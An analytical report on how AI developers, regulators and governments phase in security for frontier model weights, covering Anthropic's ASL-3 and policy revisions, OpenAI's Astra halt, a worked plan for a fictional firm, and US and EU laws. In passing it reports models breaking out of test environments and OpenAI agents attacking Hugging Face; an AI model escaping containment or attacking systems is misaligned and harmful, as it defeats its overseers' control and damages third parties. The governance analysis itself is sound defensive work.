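All three companies leave room to do less if their rivals do less, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one. But if a developer relaxes its weight security because a rival has done the same, thieves have two badly protected models to steal instead of one.

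### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 security standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had outlined the planned controls seven months earlier, in October 2024, when many of them were already in place. RAND later allowed six to 12 months for its SL3 control set, so the outline is a useful example of how early to start.

Under the outline on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), nobody has permanent high-level access to the weights. An engineer who needs access has to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get another employee's approval. The access is temporary and limited to the permissions the task needs. Research tools let staff work without reading the weights directly. Company computers run only approved programs, and devices that miss critical updates lose access until someone patches them.

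Anthropic also planned decoys, including fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these, so any attempt is strong evidence of an intruder. Decoys are cheap enough for any developer to adopt in the first few weeks, although a skilled intruder may recognise a crude one. Anthropic planned to sweep its offices for listening devices and to run tests in which outside specialists would imitate a dishonest insider or a compromised software supplier.

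ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to make weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but the standard excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that target the company. RAND designed SL3 largely around insiders. A developer could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 against insiders, who are best placed to copy the weights.

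### The change of scope in May 2025

Anthropic adopted version 2.2 of its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed upload limits the year before, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. The timing is the most damaging part of the objection. A safety policy is supposed to set requirements before the company knows how hard they will be to meet. If the company can change them a week before the deadline, it can reduce them to what it has already built.

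Anthropic replied in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 was a response to models that might help people make known biological or chemical weapons, a danger that Anthropic thinks comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it, is more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them changes the risk only slightly. The other relevant threshold covered models that automate junior research work, where the worry was sabotage by the model itself.

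The reply is reasonable for a thief who keeps the model private, but weaker for one who publishes it. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak within days or weeks, but a published file stays available forever, and anyone with enough computing power can strip out its refusals. Having few capable insiders is reassuring only if the number stays small and the company watches them, because an employee with legitimate access has already passed most of the barriers that stop an outsider.

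Anthropic's later policy puts more emphasis on insiders and theft. For the threshold of fully automated research, version 3.4 recommends that developers protect the weights even against top-tier states and against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This capability threshold is higher than the one Anthropic had in mind in 2025, so the two positions are consistent. Together, they mean the insider controls that version 2.2 put off must be ready by the next trigger.

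### What version 3 promises and what it recommends

The older policy was close to an unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

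In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework, and said that two years of use had revealed both benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The new version has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic recommends in the industry column that security be roughly in line with RAND SL4. In the company column, it promises ambitious security research projects, central monitoring of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and public risk reports, but not SL4.

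Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic accepts that this had not yet happened and says it wanted to prepare for it.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then hold back until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case. It would then have to make the same case before continuing.

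The industry is usually between these extremes, with several companies close together and some more careful than others. The policy doesn't require a delay in that situation. Evidence about competitors' security is also hard to get, because companies have good reasons to keep it secret. A delay that depends on "strong evidence" about every competitor may therefore never be triggered, however unsafe the model is.

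The change had benefits as well as drawbacks. A promise that the company expected to break would have been of little use to planners, and the new policy makes it easier to see which protections Anthropic intends to pay for. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. This freedom is useful if management is cautious, but it gives outsiders no way to make the company pause.

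### The Roadmap's security goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, first published in February 2026, sets dates for the company's own plans. Anthropic calls the entries public goals rather than hard commitments and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company failed to meet it.

Anthropic's first security goal was to choose one to three "moonshot" projects by 1 April 2026, each exploring an unusual way to stop the best-resourced attackers. *Previous goals* lists candidates including confidential computing throughout a model's life, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system that would prevent researchers from accessing raw weights. Anthropic chose two projects other than these three.

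One project was a small mock-up of the company's research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls, to find out how much these would slow people down. The company planned to finish a list of the necessary parts, with preliminary costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more immediate security hardening. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

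By October, Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It had left out most of the physical security. It planned to put inference systems (those that run finished models) into isolated environments soon, which fits RAND's view that sites for running finished models can be built now. The public update gives no figure for the lost productivity, which is the number other developers need most.

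The other project was a method for proving that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had altered the model. Anthropic built a working prototype on time and now signs all its internal token traffic. The signing has caught one rare and harmless fault. The method is related to the checks on outgoing answers described earlier, but it is meant to detect tampering.

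Anthropic listed these security goals in the October 2026 edition of the Roadmap:

| Goal | Target date | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board" | 1 July 2027 | A strong majority of a list of security improvements, with data-centre physical security and platform security added in October 2026 |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models |

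The public version doesn't include the full list of improvements, so outsiders can't tell which ones Anthropic might skip and still claim a strong majority. An attacker needs only one gap, and the improvements that are hardest to make are often the ones that matter most against a state attacker.

The dates are more worrying. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its main hardening goal isn't due until July 2027. If the early forecast is right, the trigger will come several months before the company has finished strengthening its existing systems, and well before anyone has an SL5 building. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but under the formula above it would have needed to start earlier or set a rule for the months in between.

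Some of the quick controls were also still under way. Anthropic said on 31 August 2026 that it was blocking outbound traffic by default on computing clusters and reducing the number of human and automated accounts that could reach the weights, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Models had broken out of test environments that summer, and those incidents probably did more to speed up this work than any date in the Roadmap.

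### OpenAI's halt to work on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to use its rules for capabilities that arrive early, because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Separately, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

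The company stopped three kinds of work, according to Free Press Journal:

- It paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This is training by trial and reward that prepares a model for release.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI restarted this on 28 August, ten days after it announced the measures.
- It paused a significant number of Astra and cyber research workloads, each until it met a tougher security standard.

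Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. The research workloads therefore had no common end date. This was a good stopgap because it halted specific kinds of work until a control was in place, and it gave every affected researcher a reason to help finish the security work.

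On 1 September, four days after restarting the large run, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It had already acted when it only suspected this. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development, so if OpenAI had waited for the final rating, it would already have been breaking its own rule.

The new safeguards also use computing capacity permanently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the additional monitoring at about 20%. A planner should set aside capacity for such overhead before the trigger, because a company that has promised all its chips to research and customers will have to take some back from them.

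The published accounts contain little about theft of the weights. The halt did not remove any existing copy of Astra, but it had value for weight security because of the tougher research environments.

### Anthropic's delay before training

Anthropic's delay in late 2026 dealt with theft more directly. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's actions as first steps towards rules he wants governments to adopt. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he said the main purpose of the delay was to gain time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend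 it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Delaying before training has an advantage over stopping afterwards because the new weights do not exist yet, so nobody can steal them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own. Deutscher adds that OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

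Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic alone knew the original date and alone decides when the work is good enough. It accepts that the delay probably happened, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where false statements carry legal risk.

As the criticism suggests, Anthropic's announcement could have named the controls that had to work before training began, such as a tested egress cap on the new cluster. An outside evaluator could have confirmed them without making the technical details public. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether "satisfied" means that a control was finished or that management had grown tired of waiting for it.

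### Protecting internal models more strictly than released ones

One proposal for transition plans is to give unreleased internal models the strictest protection. Companies often do the opposite and tighten security when they release a model.

An unreleased model is usually worth more to a thief than a released one. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese ones. A rival eight months behind would gain eight months by stealing a model on its first day of internal use, but only about four by stealing it at release four months later. A thief who takes the model before release also learns what the developer can do before anyone else knows.

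Internal models may also lack safeguards, as the helpful-only versions used in safety tests do, and staff may use them through tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. The developer might use an internal model in its research before outsiders have had a chance to test it.

Strict protection is also easier before release, because an internal model, unlike a public service, can run on one cluster with a tight egress cap.

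Mathur reports that Anthropic set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive frontier models, and that it plans to move more research into similar environments. According to Tech Trenches, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The 14-day rule limits what staff do with the model but not how many people can reach the weights, so it protects the weights only if access is restricted too.

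The main objection is that locking the model away could delay the safety tests needed to decide whether to release it. The people who most need flexible access, such as those fine-tuning the model or looking for dangerous behaviour, need it before release. Anthropic has faced this problem with its alignment checks. Until October 2026, its roadmap stated that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before a check was complete.

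A developer can reduce the conflict by giving safety testers access to the restricted cluster before product teams. It also must not relax security when it releases a model, because a model that helps people make weapons is as dangerous if stolen after release as before. The capability trigger should therefore set a minimum level of protection for the model's whole life, with extra protection in the months before release.

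OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also divides safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and focuses on misuse at scale after release. A weight-security plan could use the same stages and set an access list and an egress cap for each.

### A worked plan for a fictional developer

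Kestrel is an imaginary company with 600 employees and one model on sale, K4. It will start training K5 in January 2027 and hopes to finish around the end of May, use the model internally from June and sell it from September. Its testers cannot rule out that K5 will help novices make known biological weapons. K6, planned for 2029, might automate much of Kestrel's research. For now, 240 accounts can read the weights.

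The company sets two triggers. If its testers can't rule out that K5 could help with biological weapons, K5 needs protection against organised criminals and insiders, which is RAND's SL3. If K6 looks likely to automate research, it needs the SL5 network. The head of security declares when either trigger has been met. The chief executive can tighten a control on her own authority, but only the board can loosen one.

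Kestrel starts with the first steps that will stay in place. It counts every copy of the weights in January, introduces two-person authorisation for copying them by 15 February and opens its insider-threat programme in March. These have no expiry date, although the company repeats the count every month. The stopgaps all have one:

| Stopgap | In force from | Replacement | Expiry date | If the replacement is late |
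|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 20 people may read the weights | 1 February 2027 | Hardened interface, for 60 people | 30 June 2027 | Nobody uses K5 internally |
| No new copies go to customers' premises | 1 February 2027 | Key server that checks each machine by attestation | 30 September 2027 | These customers move to Kestrel's own service |
| A firewall rule caps outbound traffic | 1 March 2027 | Hardware limit on separate equipment | 31 December 2027 | Kestrel withdraws K5 from sale |
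| Staff read the weight-access logs every day | 1 March 2027 | Tested automatic alerts | 31 July 2027 | K5 stays unreleased |
| Only 40 vetted staff may use K5, on one cluster | 1 June 2027, if the interface works | Wider use after an outside red team finds no route to the weights | 31 August 2027 | K5 stays on that cluster and unreleased |

When a stopgap expires, Kestrel keeps it running but may no longer rely on it. For example, the firewall cap stays on after 31 December, because switching it off would make things worse, but Kestrel stops selling K5. The board may extend each date once, by up to 45 days, and must publish the extension. Without that rule, Kestrel would have no reason to spend money on the better cap and would be tempted to make the temporary one permanent.

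Kestrel then checks whether the interface will be ready in time. Its engineers estimate the dates:

| End of month | K5 finished | Interface ready |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 10% | 0% |
| May 2027 | 40% | 50% |
| June 2027 | 40% | 30% |
| July 2027 | 10% | 0% |
| August 2027 | 0% | 20% |

If the two projects are independent, the model has a 40% chance of being finished before the interface, the sum of 10% for an April finish, 40% × 50% for May, 40% × 20% for June and 10% × 20% for July. When that happens, the finished model waits about eight weeks on average. Starting the interface a month earlier would have cut the chance to 21%. Kestrel can still move engineers from the product team to the interface in January, while K5 is in training and there is nothing to sell.

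The 40% figure is also a reason for the company to prepare to wait. If K5 finishes training early, two authorised people encrypt the weights, move them to offline disks and delete the copies on the training cluster. Once the interface works, the safety testers get first access to the restricted cluster. Sales staff do not promise any customer K5 for September until the red team has reported.

For K6, Kestrel has to commit much earlier. It chooses a single large site by 30 September 2027, signs contracts for the chip features it needs by the end of that year and starts vetting future custodians in 2028. The builders expect to hand over the shielded building on 31 March 2029. Moving weights and staff takes another six months, so the SL5 network would be ready on 30 September 2029.

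The research team wants to start training K6 in April 2029, six months too soon. Kestrel knows this two years ahead, when it can still pay to finish the building sooner, plan a smaller K6 that would stay below the trigger, or tell its investors that the model will be late. The board chooses the later start and writes it into the budget. It also orders a rehearsal with K4 in March 2027, in which the security team must find every copy of the weights, cut off outside access and bring the service back within a day.

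## What governments require now and what they phase in

Kestrel's board can extend any deadline in its own plan, and nobody outside the company can stop it unless a law makes the deadline binding. So far, American state laws mostly require developers to describe how they protect their weights, while the European Union also requires the protection to be adequate.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish its practices and describe them truthfully, while a duty to reach a security level requires it to withstand a particular kind of attacker or install particular controls, regardless of what it has published. Under a law that requires only disclosure, a developer could truthfully announce that it can stop only amateurs (RAND's SL1) without breaking the law.

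### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

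These companies must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. One subject is how they stop insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for this, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that promises two-person authorisation and then lets one engineer copy the weights therefore breaks the law. A company that promised only "appropriate access controls" would probably face no penalty for the same thing. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague.

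A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more insiders from the threats ASL-3 must protect against would probably have been lawful under this rule, since the company published its reasons. Developers may redact details whose publication would endanger their cybersecurity but must keep the full text for five years.

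The word "unreleased" is also somewhat ambiguous, because the law does not define it. It most naturally means weights that the company has not made public, including those behind a commercial service. A company could argue that it means only models that customers cannot use yet, though the weights of models already in use are also worth stealing.

The law does not require developers to report every theft of model weights. A theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer could lawfully keep the theft secret. When a theft does qualify, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger.

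Under SB 53, nobody inspects the developer's security. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the company's own assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

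Earlier drafts were stricter. One would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not require these audits. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists other cuts, including lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing contractors from whistleblower protections.

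Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents are still protected if they report a violation to the Attorney General. This protection may be the most useful check in the law, because these employees are likely to know whether the second approver exists. However, it no longer covers contractors, which matters for weight security because contractors can hold the same logins as employees.

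### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects. The amendments also adopted the $500 million revenue threshold (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish frameworks that include their cybersecurity practices.

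New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. According to the governor's office, the agreed penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state Attorney General can enforce some of the duties.

The bigger difference is that New York has a regulator. The act gives the Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, broad power to write and enforce rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

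The department has phased in security rules before, in a 2017 regulation that gave banks and insurers 180 days to set up a cybersecurity programme, a year for measures such as multi-factor login, 18 months for encryption and two years for supplier checks. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year. A similar timetable would suit weight security, with copies and access lists first and supplier checks later. The scope of the department's new power determines whether it can impose minimum controls on AI developers or only fill in the details of what they must publish.

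### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it states that level only loosely. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. It was binding for a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce it, including through fines, on 2 August 2026.

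The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail on what "adequate" means. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Under its security provisions, a developer first names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It then adopts controls to stop them, starting from a list in an appendix that includes encryption, hardened interfaces, background checks, independent security reviews and a register of every device and place that holds the weights. A developer can substitute another control if it achieves the same objective.

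The Code also lets developers introduce controls in stages as a model becomes more capable. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to a formal transition plan, but it sets no dates. The duty to protect the weights ends once they are public or securely deleted, and it does not cover a model weaker than one anyone can already download.

The Code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated ones. But it does not specify how skilled an insider signatories must defend against, so two signatories could comply with quite different defences. The Code does not require every signatory to list state attackers, though a developer that expects them should include them.

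Signatories must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Unlike in California, this applies even if the breach hurts nobody.

The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluating a model through its interface does not show who can copy its weights, so the Commission will depend mostly on documents and outside reviewers' reports to judge weight security.

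| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on weight security | Publish practices and follow them | Publish practices | Adequate protection; the Code adds an attacker to name and a list of controls |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for new models; enforcement from August 2026 |
| When a theft is reportable | Within 15 days, if it kills or injures someone | 72 hours for incidents | Five days, under the Code |
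| Who checks | Attorney General, after the fact | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Federal guidance and contracts

The law firm Cooley described the American approach in March 2026 as state-led, in the absence of federal legislation on frontier models. In April 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which recommends keeping weights in an isolated storage area and protecting them with special hardware, but developers are not legally required to follow it.

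The federal government has more power as a customer. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI systems it buys, covering risks such as theft and dishonest staff, and to include them in its contracts. Companies that want those contracts must reach a set level of security, but a developer that finds the terms too strict can stop selling to the military and leave its model as poorly protected as before.

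Contract terms also tend to apply where the government's data is held. A developer might build a well-guarded site for the military's version of a model while a copy of nearly the same weights remains on a research cluster. To secure the weights, the contract would have to cover every copy of the model.

### What only a state can supply

Developers can hire their own guards and testers, but some information and powers belong to governments. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) identified the main ones by reviewing American security rules in other industries and interviewing 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few of whom were current employees of AI developers.

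Intelligence services may know which states are trying to steal models and how. One industry expert told the researchers that the government shares too much technical data that companies can find themselves and too little analysis that would help executives decide how much to spend. A board choosing between SL3 and a shielded building would benefit more from reliable information on whether a top state service is already targeting the company than from a list of suspicious internet addresses.

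It is difficult to warn companies about a threat without exposing the source of the intelligence. One option is a "tearline", a short version of a secret report with the sensitive details removed. The RAND study describes an exchange in which intelligence agencies write a tearline about, say, a campaign of fake emails to AI researchers, and a single lead agency passes it to the developers. Each developer searches its systems and reports back even if it finds nothing. The lead agency combines the answers, and the developers that found something receive more detail. Negative results are useful because they show how widespread the campaign is.

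The state can also look into people's backgrounds in ways that private employers cannot. The RAND study considers three routes:

- Full security clearances for staff in sensitive jobs, followed by continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records. Only US citizens are eligible.
- A narrower investigation without a clearance, for example of links to foreign intelligence. This could include foreign citizens but would need new legal authority.
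- Screening of names against government databases, with a simple pass or fail for the company.

The third route is the easiest to imagine because it has a precedent. Chemical plants once had to screen staff and visitors against a terrorism watchlist, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. But outdated records could cause an innocent researcher to lose a job. The first route would be slow because the agency that grants clearances already has a large backlog. It would also exclude many of the foreign-born researchers AI developers rely on.

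Government red teams can imitate a state attacker more convincingly than private ones because they can use secret intelligence about its methods. Their tests can also last longer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months testing a federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two to three months. Even eight months is short compared with the several years an attacker might take.

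These teams are scarce and struggle to recruit and keep staff, and those at CISA lost people in the government cuts of early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to show a government agency their weakest points, because that agency or others in government might later regulate them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens. These would build trust, though a test that the defenders know about is weak evidence of whether they would notice a real attack.

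### A national sprint to SL5

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a much larger role for the state. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, he calls for a two- to three-year national effort to develop everything SL5 requires. The White House would coordinate it across the defence, commerce and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without deciding now to use it. He argues that companies will not create this option on their own, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and would lose ground to rivals that spent less on security.

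| Area | Main steps | Proposed leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that AI companies depend on; rewrite insecure parts; make formal proofs usable by non-specialists | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Hardware | Release government anti-tampering technology to industry; fund secure chips; map the supply chain, including shipping routes | Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, among others |
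| Staff | Develop screening for sensitive jobs; harden access to weights; protect key employees from threats | CISA, with the agency that grants clearances |
| Buildings | Study feasibility, build small pilot sites, then build full-scale SL5 data centres | Defence and energy departments |
| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter; share intelligence about threats to them | NSA, US Cyber Command, the CIA |

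The building work has the clearest sequence, starting with a study of whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted. Pilot sites would come next. They would run finished models but not train them, much like the inference centres that RAND designed in 2026. They would also be used to test equipment and train staff, and could house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training. The government would build full-scale sites only after the pilots, and would own and run them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories.

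The essay estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. It gives no figure for the rest of the programme, so a legislator could not yet budget for the sprint. The pilot sites would cost far less and are the better first purchase, because they would be useful even if the government never built the large ones.

In the quarterly exercises, government teams would go well beyond ordinary testing by using software flaws that nobody else knows about, breaking into buildings, deceiving staff and logging in with employees' accounts. The company would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These exercises could begin before any new building is ready, so they would help more than any other part of the sprint during the interim period. But they would use up secret flaws that the agencies might prefer to save for foreign targets, which could limit how often the exercises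 happen.

The essay's timetable of two to three years is optimistic, because it would have to cover the feasibility study, the pilots and, if the government wanted sites it could use, the construction. Nevo is right that developing security tools does not in itself slow AI research, but moving a company's research into an SL5 site would. The developer would also have to do its most valuable work in a government-owned building. A company might accept these conditions for one especially dangerous model and refuse them for everything else.

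### What makes staged rules stick

Mitch and colleagues drew lessons from rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They found that a security regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. When any of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps.

The American electricity industry went longest without enforcement. After a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in 1965, the industry created voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made standards mandatory only in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The voluntary stage lasted about 40 years and ended because of a visible disaster. A stolen model might cause no visible event, so waiting for one before making security standards mandatory could take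 even longer.

Health record security has suffered from weak verification. For years the government relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread failures, and many lacked basic safeguards. The rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were just 60. Frontier AI would be easier to inspect because it involves only a handful of companies.

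A shortage of assessors can also undermine a strict rule. The federal programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies bought uncertified services. If a weight-security law required a certificate before a model's release, a long queue would put regulators under pressure to grant exceptions to the companies that would lose the most from waiting.

Chemical plants had a flexible security regime that many in the field would consider good practice. Only sites with dangerous quantities of certain chemicals had to take part. Those sites wrote their own plans to meet 18 security objectives, and government inspectors reviewed them. But the department in charge did not review or update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023, leaving the government unable to enforce it. This kind of lapse is especially risky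 for controls that take years to build, because a company halfway through a five-year construction project could stop when the law expired.

This history suggests that staged rules on AI weights should give the regulator its powers at the start, even if the strict requirements come later. The law should set the date of each later stage, since a regulator that has to seek new authority each time may not get it. Outside checks should also begin with the first stage, to catch weak first steps while they are still easy to fix and to give assessors experience before the stricter stages arrive.

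How detailed the rules should be depends on the control. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights is easy to inspect and leaves companies few excuses for not complying. A rule on insider threats has to allow for different kinds of staff and research. Mitch and colleagues found that detailed rules can encourage companies to tick boxes and neglect wider problems, while flexible rules let them underinvest unless a regulator reviews their plans. For weights, a sensible mixture would be a short list of fixed rules for controls that companies can put in place quickly and reviewed plans for the rest.

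Regulators can enforce rules without large fines. Across the industries in the study, they mostly gave companies a deadline to fix a problem and reserved penalties for serious or repeated failures. Losing a privilege can be a stronger threat than a fine, as when a nuclear operator loses its licence and has to close the plant.

The RAND study sketches four models for AI:

1. A law that sets mandatory standards for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, government penetration tests and the power to suspend operations.
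2. Security conditions for companies that sell AI to the government.
3. A certificate from an industry body.
4. Voluntary cooperation on standards, intelligence and testing.

Only the mandatory law would cover a high-risk developer that does not want to take part, but it would also cost the industry the most. The other three could start sooner, so a government could use them as a first stage, but the electricity industry's 40 years suggest setting the date of the second stage before starting the first.

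These lessons are more about compliance than security. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes protected their industries best, because little public data exists on how secure the companies became.

### Nuclear plants after September 2001

The best example of a binding interim rule comes from nuclear power. On 25 February 2002, five months after the September 2001 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered every operating plant to adopt "interim compensatory measures". These included more guards and patrols, barriers to keep vehicles further away and tighter checks on who could enter. Plants also had to plan how to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool after a large explosion or fire. The commission gave them until 31 August to finish.

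Six months was quick, and the commission could enforce the order because it controlled the plants' licences. The commission did not publish the permanent rule until March 2009, and it gave most plants until March 2010 to comply, so the interim stage lasted about eight years.

The first order did not address the strain on guards. Plants had to fill more posts, and many did so with overtime. The commission limited guards' working hours in a separate order in April 2003. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it relies on staff to read access logs every day or approve every sensitive action.

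The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2004 that the commission was reviewing plants' new security plans largely on paper. It expected the commission to need up to three years to test them all with mock attacks.

The permanent rule also left another gap. Plants bought pumps and other emergency equipment for use after an attack, which was a sensible response to the kind of attack people had in mind in 2002. But even after seven years of work on the permanent rule, plants were not required to protect the equipment from earthquakes or floods. The commission had to order further measures after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

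### Classified networks after 2013

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with wide access to NSA systems, gave secret documents to journalists. In February 2014, the White House issued a memorandum on "near-term measures" to reduce the risk of another large leak. According to *Insider Threat Overlays*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the memorandum required agencies to improve their practices and security culture on classified networks and to reduce the risks from privileged users, such as system administrators, whose accounts can bypass many ordinary controls.

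Before the near-term measures, a 2011 presidential order had required agencies to set up insider-threat programmes, and a 2012 policy had required them to monitor user activity on classified networks. The ODNI document, dated September 2018, turned these requirements into a detailed set of controls from the NIST catalogue that RAND later used for SL3. The interim stage lasted about four and a half years from the memorandum, or almost seven from the 2011 order.

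During that time, in spring 2016, Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which he had worked on. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the collection in March 2017. The agency's own review found that users shared administrator passwords and that the system had no effective controls on removable drives and did not monitor user activity. The reviewers could not determine exactly how much he took, but estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper estimate is 34 times the size of the 1 TB weights file used in earlier examples.

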